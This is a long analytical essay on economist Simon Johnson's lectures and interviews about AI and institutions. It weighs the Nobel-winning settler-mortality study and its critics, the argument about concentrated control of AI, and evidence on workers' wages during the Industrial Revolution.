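# Simon Johnson on AI and institutions: his lectures and interviews since Power and Progress

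## Johnson and the prize-winning study of colonial institutions

Simon Johnson is a British-American economist who teaches at MIT's business school, the Sloan School of Management. In 2007–08 he was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. His earlier books dealt with the 2008 financial crisis, US public debt and government funding of research, according to his official biography, the MIT Stone Center's *Simon Johnson*. In 2024 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, and James Robinson of the University of Chicago, for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity.

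Johnson's talks and interviews on AI run from the 2023–24 tour for *Power and Progress*, the book he wrote with Acemoglu about who gains from new machines, through Nobel week in December 2024 to the lectures of 2025 and 2026. The British government also brought him in as an adviser, naming him an "AI Ambassador" in December 2025 and chair of its new AI Economics Institute in June 2026. The study at the centre of the Nobel prize is much older and is about European colonies, not AI.

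Several terms recur in Johnson's work. Institutions are the rules that govern a society's political and economic systems. Inclusive institutions give most people strong economic and political rights. Extractive institutions concentrate power and opportunity in a small elite and transfer resources to it. In *Disease Environments, the Mortality of Europeans, and the Creation of Institutions*, the slides for his Stockholm lecture, Johnson (2024) described this transfer as the main purpose of extractive institutions. Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people used to do. New tasks are work that did not exist before a technology and that raises demand for labour. Pro-worker AI is AI designed to make workers more capable and their skills more valuable, instead of replacing them.

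### Where Europeans could live

Countries with more inclusive institutions are richer on average, but that doesn't show that the institutions made them rich. Rich countries may be able to afford better courts and less corrupt officials, or something else, such as climate, may produce both the wealth and the rules. In *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity*, the published version of the lecture, Johnson (2025) addresses this problem using the history of European empires, because a single empire set up very different rules in different places, as Britain did in Nigeria and New Zealand.

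Johnson attributes much of the difference to whether Europeans could survive there. Armies recorded their deaths, and by the early nineteenth century the records were fairly good. Among British troops stationed in Britain in the 1830s, disease killed about 15 in every 1,000 a year. The rate was under 9 in New Zealand, 71 in Bengal, 130 in Jamaica and 483 in Sierra Leone. Malaria and yellow fever caused most of the deaths in the worst places. Local adults were much safer because most had caught both diseases in childhood and had some immunity.

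Europeans knew roughly how deadly different colonies would be for settlers. In the working-paper version of *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000) describe a British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts. It rejected an island up the Gambia river because the death rate would be too high even for convicts, and chose Australia. The settlers there later demanded jury trials, freedom from arbitrary arrest and elected representatives, and the British government resisted at first but then gave way.

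The general argument is similar. Europeans who settled in large numbers wanted the rights they had had at home, and colonial authorities had reason to grant them if they hoped to attract more settlers. In places where many Europeans died, a small group of officials and merchants took power for themselves and extracted what wealth they could. The more inclusive rules were for the settlers, and Johnson says explicitly that Indigenous people typically fared no better in settler colonies than in extractive ones.

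These early rules outlasted independence. Johnson tracks them with Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a database of country experts' ratings of things like corruption and the rule of law. He finds that the gaps in these ratings between healthy, unhealthy and deadly colonies have barely changed since 1900. The income gaps have lasted too, even though life expectancy converged quickly across countries once modern medicine spread from the 1940s.

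The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), says bad rules can last because neither reformers nor the elite can make believable promises. Reformers might offer to compensate an elite for giving up power, but nobody can make them pay once the elite has lost it. The elite can likewise go back on its own promises of reform.

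Some of the best evidence for persistence comes from inside single countries. The Academy cites Melissa Dell's study of the mita, which forced men in Peru and Bolivia to work in mines until 1812. Household consumption is about 25 percent lower inside the mita's old boundary than just outside it. Neighbours on either side of the boundary share most of their climate and history, so this comparison isolates the institution's effect better than comparing Peru with Canada would, though it covers one institution in one region. In their survey of research on colonial persistence, Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025) write that the field began with differences between countries and has since changed both its focus and its tools.

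### Separating cause from correlation

To estimate a causal effect from this history, the three economists use settler mortality as an "instrument". An instrument is something that shifts the suspected cause for reasons unconnected with the outcome, so it can partly substitute for a randomised trial. Researchers cannot randomly assign good courts to colonies, but disease did something a little like that by making some places far more dangerous to Europeans than others. Present-day wealth cannot have caused deaths in 1830. So if institutions are worse today in the places that were deadly to Europeans, present-day wealth did not cause that part of the difference in institutions.

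The study's method depends on two conditions. Settler mortality must closely track today's institutions, which can be checked in the data, and it must affect today's income only through institutions. The second condition, called the "exclusion restriction", cannot be proved directly, and much of the debate about the study concerns it. Johnson argues that the diseases did not affect local people in the same way and that medicine has since transformed the disease environment, so a British soldier's chance of dying in Freetown two centuries ago should affect wages today only through institutions.

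In the 2025 lecture, Johnson plots the logarithm of income per head against the logarithm of settler mortality for 63 former colonies. The slope is −0.57 for incomes in 1995 and −0.61 for incomes in 2023. On the 2023 slope, a doubling of mortality goes with about a third less income, and the fitted line puts income in a place with 483 deaths per 1,000 at roughly an eighth of income in a place with 15. The slope measures an association and is not the causal estimate.

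In the 2023 data, a one-unit increase in log mortality is associated with a fall of about 0.82 in log income and a fall of 0.80 points in an index of institutions, which runs up to 6 and averages scores for corruption, law and order, and the quality of the bureaucracy. If mortality affects income only through institutions, dividing 0.82 by 0.80 gives the causal effect of institutions on income. One extra point on the index raises log income by 1.03, with a standard error of 0.14, which means it multiplies income by about 2.8. From this estimate, Johnson calculates that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of institutions raises income per head by about $7,840.

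The size of the effect depends a good deal on which countries are in the sample. The estimate drops to 0.67 without Africa and rises to 1.33 without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A one-point increase in the index therefore corresponds to anything from a doubling of income to nearly a quadrupling. The estimate stays clearly above zero in every version Johnson reports, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

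### The quarrel over the death rates

The study's argument depends on mortality figures, and for many colonies the data are thin. David Albouy checked the sources in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2012), a comment in the journal that had published the study. He found that 36 of the 64 countries in the original sample had a rate taken from somewhere else. Angola and Uganda, for example, had a rate from French campaigns in western Mali. The study based the rates for 16 Latin American countries on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to make them comparable with soldiers' deaths.

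He also objected that the data mix soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who die of disease far more often. Campaign rates are more common for countries that are now poor, which would bias the results towards the hypothesis. Dropping the 36 borrowed rates barely changed the basic estimate of the link between mortality and institutions (from −0.61 to −0.59), but weakened it much more once he controlled for variables such as latitude. When he also adjusted for which rates came from campaigns and which from African labourers, the basic estimate shrank to −0.35, with a standard error of 0.22, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

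Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, conceded that epidemics had inflated some of the highest death rates. They capped every rate at 250 per 1,000, the average that the leading army statistician of the time had given for West Africa. The cap strengthened the link from −0.61 to −0.94, and the link held even in the 28 countries whose data Albouy accepted. They rejected the rest of his case, arguing that discarding almost 60 percent of the sample was arbitrary, given how much doctors and life insurers of the period had written about death rates in those places, and that his coding of campaigns was inconsistent.

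For Latin America they built alternative series without the data on bishops. One uses what British insurers charged to cover sailors posted there. The 2025 lecture uses that series, capped at 250, for its causal estimates, but the slopes of −0.57 and −0.61 still use the original, uncapped figures. Another series uses deaths at British naval stations and gives the healthier parts of South America the same mortality as the United States. Without the cap, several of the estimates based on this naval series are very imprecise, though still distinguishable from zero.

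Albouy called the cap ad hoc and complained that it cancels much of the variation within Africa. He has a point, because the capped data reveal little about differences among the deadliest colonies. The study then relies on the contrast between places where Europeans could live and places where they could not, which hardly anyone doubts. So the reply defends the broad pattern better than any particular number. The dispute continued after the 2024 prize announcement. Three days later, *Controversy over recently honored claims*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, relayed a colleague's complaints about data quality and a weak instrument, though the blogger had not looked into the study.

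### Schooling and geography

Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues argued in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that the Europeans who settled in the New World may have brought "not so much their institutions, but themselves", meaning their skills and education. If so, low mortality leads to high income through schooling, and the exclusion restriction fails however accurate the death rates are. In their data, settler mortality was more closely correlated with education than with institutions.

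Johnson answers in the lecture that the most educated Europeans, the administrators and merchants, went to India and the slave ports, where they built extractive institutions. Early migrants to America and Australia were often indentured servants or convicts, and most were not fully literate. Mass schooling came later, and more readily where institutions were inclusive.

This is a good answer to the idea that settlers arrived with superior education, but a weaker one to the possibility that schooling, once it had spread, raised incomes in its own right. The Academy found the two explanations very hard to tell apart and advised taking the causal estimate "with a grain of salt". It added that the estimate is probably too high if colonial institutions also affected growth directly, because the method attributes the whole effect to present-day institutions. Easterly and Levine raise a related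 difficulty in *The European Origins of Economic Development*. They find no evidence that a very small European settlement lowered a colony's later income, and suggest that the skills and technology settlers brought more than made up for the extractive rules.

Glaeser and colleagues also objected to how institutions were measured. They said institutions are supposed to be lasting constraints, but the usual indexes record how a government is behaving at the time. In 1984 the Soviet Union ranked among the ten countries with the lowest risk of expropriation. Johnson's 2025 index comes from the same provider, but he also uses V-Dem scores to show the link between mortality and institutions.

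Johnson opens his lecture with Korea, arguing that its two halves diverged after the country split because of their institutions. Glaeser and colleagues point out that both halves were dictatorships until 1980, by which time the South already had twice the North's income. The South's growth therefore started before it became a democracy. Johnson can reply that the South had private property all along, but the strength of that reply depends largely on whether a policy that a dictator is free to reverse counts as an institution.

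Geography was the main rival explanation when the study first appeared, and the study's case is stronger here. Tropical countries are poorer on average, but distance from the equator adds almost no explanatory power once institutions are taken into account. Geographic controls mattered more in Albouy's smaller sample, however, which is a reason for caution. A separate finding is harder to explain by climate. Among colonised countries, those that were more urban in 1500, and so probably richer, tend to be poorer now, with no matching reversal in their climates. The Academy notes that countries Europeans did not colonise show no such reversal in income. Johnson himself thinks geography mattered a great deal, through the diseases that determined where Europeans would settle.

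In *Acemoglu, Johnson, and Robinson*, a review of the laureates' work, Cantoni and Yuchtman use the phrase "historically contingent causal effects", which fits the study well. Each former colony contributes one death rate, fixed before 1900, and one figure for average income. This design can explain long-run differences in average income between countries, but it cannot show how quickly a reform made today would produce results, or who inside a country gets the money. Johnson makes the second point himself with the example of the United States, which V-Dem rates as one of the most inclusive countries throughout its history, though it held 3.95 million people in slavery in 1860.

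## From institutions to the control of AI

The colonial study is about differences in average income between countries, while Johnson's argument about AI is mostly about power inside one country, the United States. He connects the two in several steps. Inclusive institutions let a country lead in technology. That lead makes a few companies rich, and their bosses choose what to build. They build for people like themselves. Other people lose good jobs while online debate gets angrier, which weakens democracy, and institutions then become more extractive. He made this argument piecemeal, in lectures and interviews between October 2024 and June 2025.

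### From good institutions to a "vision oligarchy"

In the slides for his Stockholm lecture of 8 December 2024, Johnson wrote that countries with strong institutions are now better placed to invent technology, create good jobs and set the global rules. According to MIT Sloan's report on the lecture, *Drawing a line from colonialism to artificial intelligence*, he said that whether a country makes computer chips or sews other people's clothes goes back to its institutions during nineteenth-century industrialisation. In June 2025, he told Bruce Edwards in an interview for the IMF's magazine that the US drives AI because it "built really good institutions".

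This step has some statistical support. In *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu (2024) used settler mortality to estimate the effect of institutions on technology as well as on income. He estimated that, among former colonies, one extra point on the World Bank's rule-of-law index makes an economy about 1.9 times as productive with the same labour and capital. It also raises an index of how technologically advanced a country's exports are by 0.84, with a standard error of 0.17. All the disputes about the settler death rates apply to these estimates too.

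They also leave out China, which was not in the sample of colonies and is the obvious problem for this step. Johnson told Edwards that China received Western technology in the 1980s and now sells its own, including AI, and that few countries manage such a change. China's institutions are not inclusive by his definition, so inclusive institutions may help a country lead without being necessary. In the published lecture, Johnson notes that extractive countries can grow because technology invented elsewhere spreads to them. That explains catching up better than it explains competing at the frontier.

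In October 2024, soon after the prize announcement, Johnson told AFP that AI mostly benefits the big technology companies, and asked whether society should put so much power in the hands of a few men (Le Moel, 2024, *Are tech billionaires hijacking our future?*). He warned that if "tech gurus" dominate what gets developed, everyone else will get a future designed to increase the gurus' wealth.

Johnson and Acemoglu call this a "vision oligarchy." When Edwards asked in June 2025 whether a Big Tech oligarchy was a real concern, Johnson said perhaps not in the traditional sense, but that a vision oligarchy was. He meant that a few people control the idea of what a technology can and should be. He gave the example of people who complain that America has AI and Europe doesn't, without asking what AI is and what its makers are building with it. Persuasion is a large part of this kind of power.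 The economist Joshua Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, called the account of how persuasion creates power the most interesting contribution of *Power and Progress*.

Johnson told Edwards that technology bosses are highly educated, mostly white and mostly men, and are naturally drawn to inventions that suit people like themselves and to places where they see money. He doesn't accuse them of bad intentions. His account of their motives is plausible, but he offered no data on which products AI companies build and which they turn down. A company that wants a billion customers also has a reason to build for people unlike its founders.

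### How democracy suffers

On the day of the prize announcement, Johnson told Geoff Bennett of PBS that rich democracies had failed for four decades to deliver the shared prosperity they had promised, and their institutions had lost legitimacy as a result. In July 2026 he told Wong (2026), in *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*, that AI would probably, by default, replace many people in routine jobs, which would add to the disappointment.

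The other source of damage is online debate. Johnson told Le Moel that Meta and Alphabet make their money from advertising, which is profitable when people keep looking at the screen. Anger keeps them looking, so the companies profit when users shout at each other in ways they never would in person.

One objection to this claim comes from the economist Tyler Cowen (2026). In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, a conversation from July 2026, he pointed out that printing presses spread Marx and Lenin, with far worse consequences than anything social media has done, and that liberals defend a free press anyway. Acemoglu replied that books reach everyone in the same form, whereas an algorithm can find one person's weakness and "fan the flames". The distinction is real, but neither man offered a measurement of the harm the algorithms do.

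In the conclusion of the 2025 version of the lecture, Johnson writes that extractive arrangements can exist inside countries that count as inclusive on average. Growth needs people who can build large companies, but letting them become powerful oligarchs is likely to make institutions more extractive. He told Edwards that AI, which American institutions made possible, could undermine American democracy and leave a few people with the income and the power.

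### The cotton gin and the railways

Johnson's best historical case for extraction inside an inclusive country is the cotton gin, a machine from the 1790s that separates cotton fibre from seed. British factories had mechanised spinning and needed far more raw cotton. Britain imported about 2,000 tons in 1772, mostly from India, and 45,200 tons in 1816, much of it from the United States. Johnson says the gin let planters process upland cotton, which grew far inland. Slaveholders then forced roughly a million enslaved people to move to what became the Deep South. The enslaved population, just under 700,000 in 1790, grew more than fivefold by 1860, when 57 percent of the people in South Carolina were enslaved.

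The cotton gin made slavery more profitable in a country that V-Dem ranks among the most inclusive of its time. So a good national score doesn't guarantee that a new technology will help the people who work with it. Planters across the South adopted the gin because the law already let them own their workers. The inventor's ideas about the future hardly mattered, so the case has little to do with a vision oligarchy.

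Railways had different effects under different rulers. They joined regional markets into a national one in the United States and served colonial control in India. Some rulers had reasons not to want industry at all. Acemoglu quotes Friedrich von Gentz, a political adviser in the Habsburg Empire, who did not want the masses to become well-off and independent: "How could we otherwise rule over them?"

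Newly rich groups have also made institutions less extractive. In work that Johnson summarises in the lecture, he and his co-authors found that Atlantic trade enriched British merchants, who then wanted protection from a king with the power to seize their property. They pressed for political representation, and the stronger property rights that resulted also helped inventors from modest backgrounds. It is less clear that the owners of today's AI companies need similar protection from anyone more powerful than themselves.

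### Acemoglu's framework

In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) presents what he describes as a simple framework for connecting his work on institutions with his research on innovation. The model has two groups, the rich and the poor, and a curve that he calls the utility-technology possibilities frontier. Each point on the curve is a combination of living standards that the two groups could have, given the society's institutions and technology. A change in the balance of power moves society along the curve, while a change in technology or institutions can move the curve itself.

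The model explains why an elite might prefer a worse technology. In an invented example, the elite gets 60 out of a total of 100 under the old technology and 50 out of 150 under a better one. Everyone else would gain 60 from the switch and could compensate the elite for its loss of 10. If society has no efficient way to make that payment, the elite blocks the change. Acemoglu calls this the "economic losers" mechanism. In the "political losers" version, payment is possible, but the elite still blocks the change because the new technology might make other people strong enough to remove the elite from power.

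For the digital age, the model starts with a shift in power from labour to capital, and from manual workers to professionals. That shift leads companies to develop more automation, which changes the curve to the workers' disadvantage, and AI intensifies the trend. Acemoglu then draws two branches, one for pro-worker AI and one for excessive automation, each with a different set of possible outcomes for the two groups.

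In Johnson's argument, power shapes technology, and technology then shapes who can get what. The colonial regressions lack this mechanism. The older cases fit AI only partly, because colonial and Habsburg elites held technology back, while AI companies are rushing to develop it. Only the part of the argument about the direction of technology carries over. The lecture's diagrams for AI contain no estimates, so no one can use them to determine which branch the world is on.

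### Would inclusive institutions hold?

The colonial study can't settle this either, because its data don't measure whether a few companies control a technology within a country, or how such control affects that country's democracy. Acemoglu acknowledged this gap in Stockholm, where he listed monopoly power in the age of AI among the subjects for future research. He also listed the idea of AI as a "critical juncture", a moment when differences between institutions matter more than usual.

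The study's finding that institutions persist seems to count against Johnson. If the gaps between countries' institutions have barely changed since 1900, inclusive institutions might also withstand AI. Johnson answers that strong institutions sustain themselves only while they deliver shared prosperity. He thinks rapid automation, too much globalisation and weaker representation for workers can undermine even the strongest democracy.

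He states this condition without testing it, and his own data don't fit it well. He says shared prosperity has been failing since the 1980s, yet he describes the United States as consistently inclusive on V-Dem ratings that run to 2023. He could reply that the damage comes slowly, though that would make his claim hard to disprove for decades, or that a national average hides the damage, as it did under slavery.

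American history supports both sides. At the end of the nineteenth century the "robber barons" turned industrial fortunes into political power, and reformers then won the direct election of senators and a federal income tax. During Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, Black Americans briefly held two Senate seats and 14 House seats. But many planters had kept their land and still relied on cheap Black labour, and after 1876 the white elite reversed most of the political gains. This is the lecture's closest parallel to the last step of Johnson's argument, because concentrated wealth outlived a reform and then helped to undo it. But the planters' power also rested on organised violence, which makes them a poor match for technology companies.

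Johnson's preferred comparison is with finance. He told Edwards that when he was at the IMF before the 2008 crisis, people deferred too much to the "smartest guys in the room". He thinks Big Tech now has the same prestige and access. In earlier work with James Kwak, he argued that the American financial industry had helped cause the crisis by using its growing power to push for excessive deregulation.

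The parallel is good evidence that deference to an admired industry can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that institutions will give way. Johnson writes that later reforms made the financial system safer and that there has been no repeat so far, though he thinks the bailouts fed resentment by suggesting that rich Americans get special treatment. Banks also failed within weeks and in public, which made reform urgent, whereas a gradual tilt towards extraction might never create that urgency.

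### How concentrated is control?

Johnson told Edwards in June 2025 that it "looks like" 95 percent of the money spent on AI development is in the US, with 3 percent in Europe and 2 percent in the rest of the world. He gave no source for the split, and he left out China because its spending is unknown. American companies were still attracting enormous sums a year later, when Cowen described Anthropic as a trillion-dollar company, but one valuation can't confirm a worldwide share. The omission of China matters more than the exact percentages, because without it the figures can't show that Americans control AI. Spending is also a poor measure of who can use the results.

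Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Cowen said that many large American corporations already use open models, often Chinese ones, and that by some estimates these are only about nine months behind the best proprietary systems. He asked why anyone should worry about AI centralising power in such a competitive market. He argued that the gains will go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics.

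Acemoglu gave this outcome a probability of about 30 percent, but said he was making the number up. He thinks the valuations of AI companies and the rivalry between the US and China point to a winner-takes-most market. He also called the approach centralising because it puts all the available data into one general model, even if others can copy that model. He would prefer many specialised models, and said China has more of them than the US.

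Cowen has the stronger argument about market power, because a company can't easily charge monopoly prices when a slightly older rival model is free to download. Free models affect the argument about vision less, because someone who downloads a general chatbot also gets its makers' decisions about what to train it for. Users can change some of those decisions, but most won't. Chinese models add decision-makers, but in a country with much less inclusive institutions. They weaken the claim that a few Americans control AI, but do less to weaken the broader claim that a few people control it.

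In a November 2026 episode of Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*, Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who won the Nobel prize in 2025, called AI investment something of a speculative bubble. If he is right, the high valuations that Acemoglu uses as evidence may show only that investors expect a winner, not that there will be one.

Mokyr shares some of Johnson's worries and fears for the institutions around technology, including tolerance for heretical ideas and the competition that keeps dominant firms from abusing their position. But he is less worried about AI itself, and he wants to move faster despite the likely bubble because ageing populations and climate change are urgent problems. Johnson wants more debate about the direction first. They disagree largely about whether more harm would come from delay or from choosing a bad direction that powerful people then defend.

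### Remedies aimed at control

Johnson's first remedy is a wider debate about what AI is for. MIT Sloan reported that in Stockholm he urged leaders to ask what they are inventing, why, and whose lives it improves. Acemoglu made a similar case in a series of questions in October 2026, writing that a democracy can't leave AI's direction to experts if AI will change every part of life. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects the questions with Gans's replies.

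Johnson listed the likely objections himself: politics is too polarised, most citizens don't understand AI well enough, competition will discipline the companies, and their leaders are enlightened enough to trust. He answered the first by saying that big challenges sometimes bring societies together. That answer is more a hope than an argument, and it also shows a circularity in his position, because he wants public debate to steer digital technology but thinks digital technology has damaged public debate.

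Gans accepts part of the diagnosis. He writes that a person always chooses the objective a machine-learning system pursues, so the people in AI labs impose their choices on the AI and then on everyone else. But he disagrees with Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains. Gans thinks this would discourage experiments and leave the remaining experiments to a few people, worsening the concentration that worries Acemoglu and Johnson.

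Johnson has been vaguer than Acemoglu here. He told Edwards that "some guardrails" around Big Tech might be necessary and that governments should have policies and safeguards ready, but he did not say which ones. Gans's objection therefore applies to him only if the guardrails turn out to be very restrictive.

According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Gans argues in a separate study that people can learn about some harms, such as lost jobs, only by using AI, so slowing it down makes little sense. He makes an exception for irreversible changes. Damage to institutions may fall under that exception, because Johnson's research suggests that extractive institutions last for centuries once they are in place. If so, society should not rely on trial and error to discover it. The case for caution then depends on whether AI does make institutions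 more extractive, which is the least tested part of Johnson's argument.

His most specific remedy is a tax on digital advertising, which he and Acemoglu propose. Times Higher Education's *Nobel economist Simon Johnson* (2024) gives the rate as 50 percent of revenue above $500 million. Johnson told Le Moel that a high tax would raise about $200 billion for the US, some of which Congress could spend on mental health. He compares digital advertising to tobacco and junk food, which he would tax heavily but not ban. He hopes the tax will push companies to make money in other ways.

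Those two aims conflict, because the more the tax changes how companies earn their money, the less it raises. At a rate of 50 percent, raising $200 billion requires $400 billion of advertising revenue above the threshold. Governments accept the same conflict in tobacco taxes, but it makes $200 billion an unreliable figure to budget around.

The tax is also better suited to addressing online anger than the control of AI. Companies would pay nothing on income from selling AI subscriptions or automation software to employers, so the tax could even encourage advertising companies to move into those businesses. Acemoglu's suggestion to Cowen addresses online anger more directly, by having social media show users only posts from accounts they have chosen, in chronological order. It would also leave the companies' control over AI unchanged. Johnson admitted to Times Higher Education that the tax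 "isn't a mainstream idea yet", but said that in public policy the answer is always no until someone rings up and asks for the plan.

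## What the history of machines shows about who gains

Johnson worries about who controls AI because he thinks history shows that new technology doesn't raise most people's living standards by itself, a claim he made while promoting *Power and Progress* in 2023 and has repeated since. He said on the podcast Pondering AI that the opposite belief is so common among economists that it had no name, so he and Acemoglu called it the "productivity bandwagon". On that view, better technology makes workers more productive, employers want more of them, and wages rise. Johnson accepts that this sometimes happens but denies that it is automatic.

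### Average and marginal productivity

Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Wages depend more on marginal productivity, the value of what one additional worker would add, because that is what an employer gains by hiring someone. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) explain in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that economists generally presume the two rise together. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard textbook model, marginal productivity is a fixed fraction of average productivity, so they must. If the fraction is 0.6 and average productivity rises from 10 units to 20, an additional worker adds 12 units instead of 6. But automation hands workers' tasks to machines, which can shrink the fraction. If it falls to 0.3 while average productivity doubles, an additional worker still adds only 6 units.

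A hypothetical factory has 100 workers who each make 10 units, for a total of 1,000. It buys machines that let 50 workers make the same 1,000. Output per worker has doubled, but if the factory can't sell more than 1,000 units, a 51st worker adds nothing. All 100 keep their jobs only if sales double or the factory finds new tasks for the other 50. If lower prices raise sales by half, it needs 75 workers, and the remaining 25 have to look for jobs elsewhere. Other industries may hire them, since customers who pay less for one thing can spend more on another, but there may not be enough jobs at the old wage.

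Acemoglu and Johnson think creating new tasks is the more powerful remedy, because it directly raises the value of hiring another person. Wages also depend on bargaining power. Where employers can coerce workers, or workers can't organise, wages may stay low even though hiring another person has become more valuable.

### Medieval farms and cotton mills

Johnson's medieval case is mainly about coercion. In the 2023 Conversations with Tyler interview *Simon Johnson on Banking, Technology, and Prosperity*, he told Tyler Cowen that writing the book had changed his mind most about the Middle Ages. He had learned at school that little innovation took place between the fall of Rome and the Renaissance, but he found a great deal, especially in farming and commerce. Peasants produced more, but landowners and the church squeezed them harder and spent much of the proceeds on cathedrals. Cowen pointed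 out that the old view still held for some 400 years of that period, and Johnson largely agreed. Lords restricted whom peasants could work for, so the case is a poor guide to places where workers can quit.

The British cotton industry is a better test because it mechanised twice, with opposite results. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. The machines displaced hand spinners, but they also made yarn cheap and plentiful, which created more work for weavers, who still used handlooms at home. Weavers prospered between about 1780 and 1800, and many former spinners took up weaving.

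After the power loom arrived, handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory pay stayed at around 120. The number of handloom weavers still rose, to about 240,000, because most had no better work available. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that the average real wage across the cotton industry fell by about half in those years, even though the industry was innovating faster than any other large one.

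The power loom can't explain all of the fall in weavers' pay. By Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and weavers' piece rates had been falling since 1800, before there were many power looms. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so overcrowding in the trade probably caused part of the early fall. The machines then made a recovery impossible, and by 1830 pay was down to 75 pence.

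Weavers lost independence as well as pay. Acemoglu and Johnson draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, who described how weavers had set their own hours and worked alongside their families. Factory owners took that control away and hired women and children, who were cheaper and easier to discipline. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and before 1832 fewer than 10 percent of men could vote.

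Johnson has given several figures for how long the benefits took to arrive. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on AI and the workforce* (October 2024), he said the good jobs took 60 years to reach northern England. In Brookings' *People Over Robots* (2023), a discussion with the development economist Lant Pritchett, he said 120 years. Both counts end in the 1840s, when small children were still pushing coal carts underground, but the 120 years start with a silk mill near Derby in the 1720s and the 60 years with the cotton boom of the 1780s. The 60-year count is fairer because a single silk mill did not transform the economy.

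### What British workers earned

Economic historians broadly agree with Johnson that wages rose slowly. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compared output per worker with real earnings (pay adjusted for the cost of living). Crafts took his earnings figures from Robert Allen, whose price index Acemoglu and Johnson also prefer.

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real earnings (1770 = 100) |
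|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 |

Earnings rose by only 14 percent in the 60 years to 1830, then began to catch up. Other historians estimate that earnings rose between 1780 and 1840 by 12 percent (Charles Feinstein), 35 percent (Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf) or 46.5 percent (Gregory Clark). Even Clark's figure is well under 1 percent a year, but it is higher than the rise in output per worker over the same period, which was about 38 percent.

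Crafts is the most serious critic of the idea that the rich took the gains. He wrote three years before *Power and Progress* came out, in response to similar claims by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo and by Carl Benedikt Frey. In his view, wages grew slowly because productivity did, which left little to share. The famous inventions transformed only a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4 percent of workers.

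Crafts also estimates that labour's share of national income dipped in the late eighteenth century but was almost the same in 1860 (60 percent) as in 1770 (61 percent). Profits' share rose from 17 to 31 percent, mostly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 percent. Allen had earlier estimated that labour's share fell to 44 percent by 1860. The estimates differ because Allen adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, while Crafts adjusted them for the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton goods, which were rapidly getting cheaper. Crafts's method is right for dividing up national income, but Allen's is better for measuring living standards.

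This counts against Johnson's statement to Pondering AI that the benefits "fell into the hands of just a very few people", but not against what he says about the long wait or the weavers, whose experience Crafts himself calls devastating.

Crafts raises another difficulty by asking what would have happened without the machines. Britain's population grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice as fast as the pre-industrial economy could have supported without wages falling. He estimates that in earlier times the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25 percent. Instead, wages rose a little. If he is right, technology was already helping workers while their wages looked almost flat, and Johnson's before-and-after comparisons miss that benefit.

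Cowen put a different objection to Johnson, based on *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*. In that paper, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda found that real wages rose sharply in the industrialising north of England and fell in the previously richer south. Cowen asked whether sustained technological progress doesn't usually make most people better off fairly quickly. Johnson agreed with Mokyr that some people gained in some places, but pointed to the terrible conditions in Manchester in the 1830s and in the coal mines in the 1840s. He did not think people there saw much improvement until after the 1850s.

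In a later, fuller reply, Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that the measure used by Kelly and his co-authors implies a national rise in real wages of only 8 to 13 percent between 1770 and 1833, depending on the price index. That answers the claim about the whole country, but not the regional pattern. The measure uses farm wages, and if those rose most near the factories, industry was probably already raising local wages by competing for workers. Workers in the north could have earned more and still lived worse, in crowded towns with filthy water, and much of the disagreement is over how to weigh the higher pay against those conditions.

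### From Ford to the digital age

Acemoglu and Johnson say new tasks became widespread in Britain after about 1850, once the railway age had begun. Trade unions and a wider right to vote then helped workers claim a share of the gains. Johnson's favourite example of automation that went well comes from the United States, which had few skilled artisans and many unskilled workers. Its manufacturers standardised parts and processes to make unskilled people productive. This approach became known as the American System of Manufacturing, and Henry Ford took it further by putting car production on an electrified assembly line.

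In Carnegie Council's *Technological Progress, with Simon Johnson* (2023), Johnson said that when Ford started, about 40,000 people worked in the car industry and made about as many cars. By the end of the 1920s, 400,000 people were making about 3 million. He attributes this growth to the assembly line's new tasks, many of which required judgement and paid well, and to the work of supplying materials and selling and repairing cars.

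These figures imply that output per worker rose from one car a year to 7.5, while total output rose 75-fold. That tenfold difference would have created many jobs even if the work had stayed the same, so the Ford case doesn't separate the effect of new tasks from that of a huge new market. The starting point is also uncertain, since Johnson gave a figure of 2,400 cars for 1900 on Pondering AI but said 20,000 or 30,000 in EconoFact's *The Social Bias of Technological Change* (2023).

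Johnson describes the 1950s to the 1970s as very good for shared prosperity in Western Europe, North America and Japan. Unions of American dockworkers and car workers accepted new machines but insisted on training for their members. After 1980, he says, digital technology removed many middle-income jobs without creating enough new tasks for the people who had held them. Many moved into lower-paid work and competed with the people already doing it. Earnings rose for graduates but were flat or falling for American men without degrees.

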